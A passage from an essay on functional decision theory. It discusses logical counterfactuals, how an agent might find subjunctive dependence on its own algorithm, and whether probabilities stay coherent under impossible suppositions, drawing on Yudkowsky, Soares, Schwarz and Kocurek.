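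Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't define the operator, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of how changing one logical fact affects others, and they apply the ordinary do operator to it. Pearl explained how to derive a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they aren't sure that a graph of Pearl's kind can represent these dependences at all. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also say that a full version of the theory needs an account of logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity.

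Yudkowsky and Soares are reassured that mathematicians can easily reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. But like the Fermat example from 1993, this shows only that people can reason about a statement whose truth they don't yet know. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a stronger point, that the agent needs only a small part of the full theory. It has to know how a predictor's prediction would change with its output, not what would happen to arithmetic if 91 were prime.

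It is hard for an agent to find the places where its own algorithm runs. A detailed model of the world describes molecules, and the agent would have to find the algorithms among them. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise a copy of itself written in a foreign programming language, or one that its author had disguised. Other agents may also base their decisions on a rough model of the agent without containing a copy of it.

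Proofs about source code don't provide the arrows either, because a proof that two programs agree on one input doesn't show that either output depends on the other, or that both depend on the same function. Suppose the agent cooperates, and its opponent is a program whose only instruction is to cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove that the two outputs are equal, but the opponent would still cooperate if the agent defected.

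We could require the programs to agree on every input, but then we would have to decide how changing one output affects the others, a problem Schwarz raises. Suppose functional decision theory in fact gives one output for problem P and another for problem Q. If we imagine a different output for P, does the output for Q stay the same? If it changes, an agent might choose an action in P because of its advantages in Q. We faced a similar question with the two definitions of multiplication, when we asked which other products change with 2 × 6.

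### Attempts to find the arrows

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to infer the arrows from probabilities, as statisticians do for ordinary causes. We start by guessing how the relevant facts depend on each other, then revise the guess until the independences it implies match the agent's probabilities. This works only while the agent is uncertain about the facts. An agent that is already certain of them would have to return to an earlier state of belief, which causes difficulties for a logical inductor.

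The proposal's alternative is to compare proofs. Two facts depend on each other if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their two shortest proofs combined, since the proofs then share steps. The agent could use this test even on facts it already knows. But a reader noted that it can detect only positive dependence, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. The measure is also symmetric, so it can't determine which way an arrow between two facts should point. The proposal admits that in either version, the first graph comes from intuition.

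*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids the general problem and looks only for connections that an agent can test and use. It starts from an example by the philosopher William MacAskill. A foreign calculator is like ours, but it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. MacAskill argues that no fact settles whether the two run the same algorithm. The pragmatic answer is that we can turn either calculator's answers into the other's by relabelling them, and an agent needs nothing more. It then decides as follows:

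1. Find the action that causal decision theory favours, and its expected payoff.
2. Look for processes in the world that match the agent's own decision procedure after relabelling.
3. For each match, find the best choice on the assumption that the matching process will change along with the agent's own. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real.
4. If the best such choice beats the causal one, make it. Otherwise take the causal action.

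Suppose the agent expects box B to be empty unless the predictor simulated it. It then takes B alone if it thinks the probability that it was simulated is above 0.1%, because 0.1% of $1,000,000 is $1,000. If the predictor instead reads a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes, the agent finds no process that matches its decision procedure, so it takes both.

The agent can gather evidence that two processes match by giving both many different inputs and trying to make them disagree, or by checking a predictor's record in randomised trials. A partial match is enough if it covers the choice at hand. Such testing seems to me the most promising reply to the objection that nobody can do experiments on mathematics, since experiments can at least establish that two machines compute the same function.

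The author says the proposal needs no theory of counterpossibles, but it still requires the agent to consider outputs that its code may be unable to produce. In a note, the author concedes that the agent acts as if it had a do operator that sets its own function and the matching one together. The agent avoids contradiction because fixed rules stop its reasoning before it reaches one. A predictor that rewarded the agent for making its second-best choice would still defeat the agent.

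### Supposing that the program was different

When we edited an inference graph for the banknote program, we found two ways to suppose that it returned 0: its code was different, or the same code gave a different output. In functional decision theory, we suppose that the same code gave a different output, which is impossible. Some of the theory's critics and sympathisers would instead suppose that the code was different, which is possible but contrary to fact.

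Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), bases this choice on the meaning of "my decision algorithm". The phrase can refer to the particular function the agent actually uses, which could not have had a different output. It can also refer to whatever function the agent uses in the imagined situation, just as "the tallest building in town" can refer to different buildings at different times. The supposition is possible on this second reading, because an agent could easily have used another function that takes both boxes. Kocurek thinks this reading arguably still leads the agent to take only B and to smoke. The reading also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they follow.

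The impossibility returns if the agent is certain that it would use the same function even if its algorithm's output were different. Kocurek thinks such certainty is rare in people but may be reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

However, the impossibility returns only if the agent both reads its code and holds it fixed while making the supposition. A program can be certain what its code is and still suppose that its programmers had written something else, just as a woman who knows she is in Paris can suppose that she had gone to Rome. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares require the agent to hold its code fixed, and suggests that it could simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

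Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar alternative, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, and argue that it gains nothing. The predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's real function. If the agent imagines using another function while the prediction stays the same, it loses the connection between its choice and the contents of the opaque box. To keep that connection, it must also imagine that anyone predicting its real function would predict the new function's output instead. It then needs to know what would follow if its real function had a different output, which is the question it was trying to avoid.

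This argument is convincing if the agent imagines switching functions at the moment of choice, but less so if it supposes that it had the other function all along. In that case, a predictor who read its code yesterday would have read different code and made a different prediction, and nothing impossible would have happened.

But suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that a distant civilisation wrote independently, and both programs compute the same function. If the agent's programmers had written different code, the distant program would have stayed the same. The agent can treat its opponent's choice as varying with its own only by supposing that their shared function had a different output. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about cases where neither program was copied from the other or from a common source, which are the cases that take subjunctive dependence furthest.

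Another proposal makes the agent's source code depend on its policy. A robot might read its own code, which it calls "A", turn left, and later wonder what would have happened if it had turned right. Under this proposal, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, so it would have read something other than "A". This also blocks spurious counterfactuals. The robot can't use a proof that code A turns left to infer what would happen if it turned right, because its code would then not be A.

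The disadvantage is that the supposition changes the past. If the code was different, the programmers did something different, and there was some reason for that. A critic of the proposal imagines a robot that has learned over a long life that turning left always pays ten dollars. The most likely world in which it turns right might be very unlike ours, and turning right there might pay a hundred. The robot could then turn right because of a reward that exists only in that world. The proposer replies that it is even stranger to suppose that a program designed to choose the best option chooses a worse one while its code stays the same.

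The same author earlier favoured a view on which there is no fact about what would have happened. While it is deciding, an agent can use ordinary "if … then" statements about each action, as proof-based updateless decision theory does. Once it knows what it does, every such statement about the other actions is trivially true. The view therefore has the usual problem of spurious counterfactuals. It also gives people no common standard for judging a decision afterwards, since a question that is settled for one observer may be open for another. Demski's proposal, by contrast, lets an agent hold beliefs about actions it doesn't take without deriving them from such statements.

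Another proposal is that the agent answer the question inside a simplified model of itself. A single node would represent "I take this action", "my code returns this action" and perhaps even "my programmers don't see this as a bug". The agent could set that node without contradiction, because the model leaves out the details that would rule out the action. People probably do something like this when they imagine acting differently. But somebody still has to choose what the node includes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only box B if the node includes the prediction, and both boxes otherwise.

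### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

An agent that holds its code fixed has to suppose something impossible, and Schwarz argues that its probabilities would then break the rules of probability theory:

1. After making the supposition, the agent should still be certain of elementary mathematics, such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If it were no longer sure whether 0 = 1, it couldn't calculate anything.
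2. Those axioms imply what its algorithm really returns, so they imply that the supposition is false.
3. The agent is certain of the axioms. In a coherent set of probabilities, whatever follows from certainties is also certain, so the agent should be certain that the supposition is false.
4. But the agent has just given the supposition probability 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory meets the conditions of a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected payoff from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when it supposes something.

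Kocurek replies that we have to distinguish the logical words the agent uses from those the theorist uses to describe it. Let ∧ and ¬ be the agent's "and" and "not", and let AND and NOT be the theorist's. To the theorist, ¬A is just another sentence in the agent's language, which might be true in an imagined situation where A is also true. NOT A is true exactly when A isn't. If the agent supposes A ∧ ¬A, it can have these probabilities:

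| Statement | Probability under the supposition |
|---|---|
| A ∧ ¬A | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| ¬A | 1 |
| NOT A | 0 |
| A AND NOT A | 0 |

The probabilities of A and ¬A add up to 2, but the rules of probability concern A and NOT A, whose probabilities add up to 1. In Schwarz's example, the agent's arithmetical words must also change meaning so that the agent's axioms and the supposition can both be true. This applies the meaning-shift account of counterpossibles to an agent's beliefs.

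The reply shows that an agent can suppose an impossibility and still have probabilities that obey the rules as the theorist states them. But these rules now constrain the agent much less. They allow it to be certain that box B is full and also, in its own sense of "not", certain that B is not full. We would then have to decide which of the two determines the payoff before we could calculate an expected value.

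Kocurek acknowledges that the agent also needs a way to choose among the many possible reinterpretations, and that which ones are reasonable depends on context. One of his suggestions is that artificial agents could use ordinary machine learning to learn which graphs or rankings of worlds earn the most in a range of typical problems. Such training would reward a graph for the payoffs of the actions the agent takes. A graph on which taking the five-dollar note yields nothing would score as well as one on which it yields five dollars, because both lead the agent to take the ten-dollar note.
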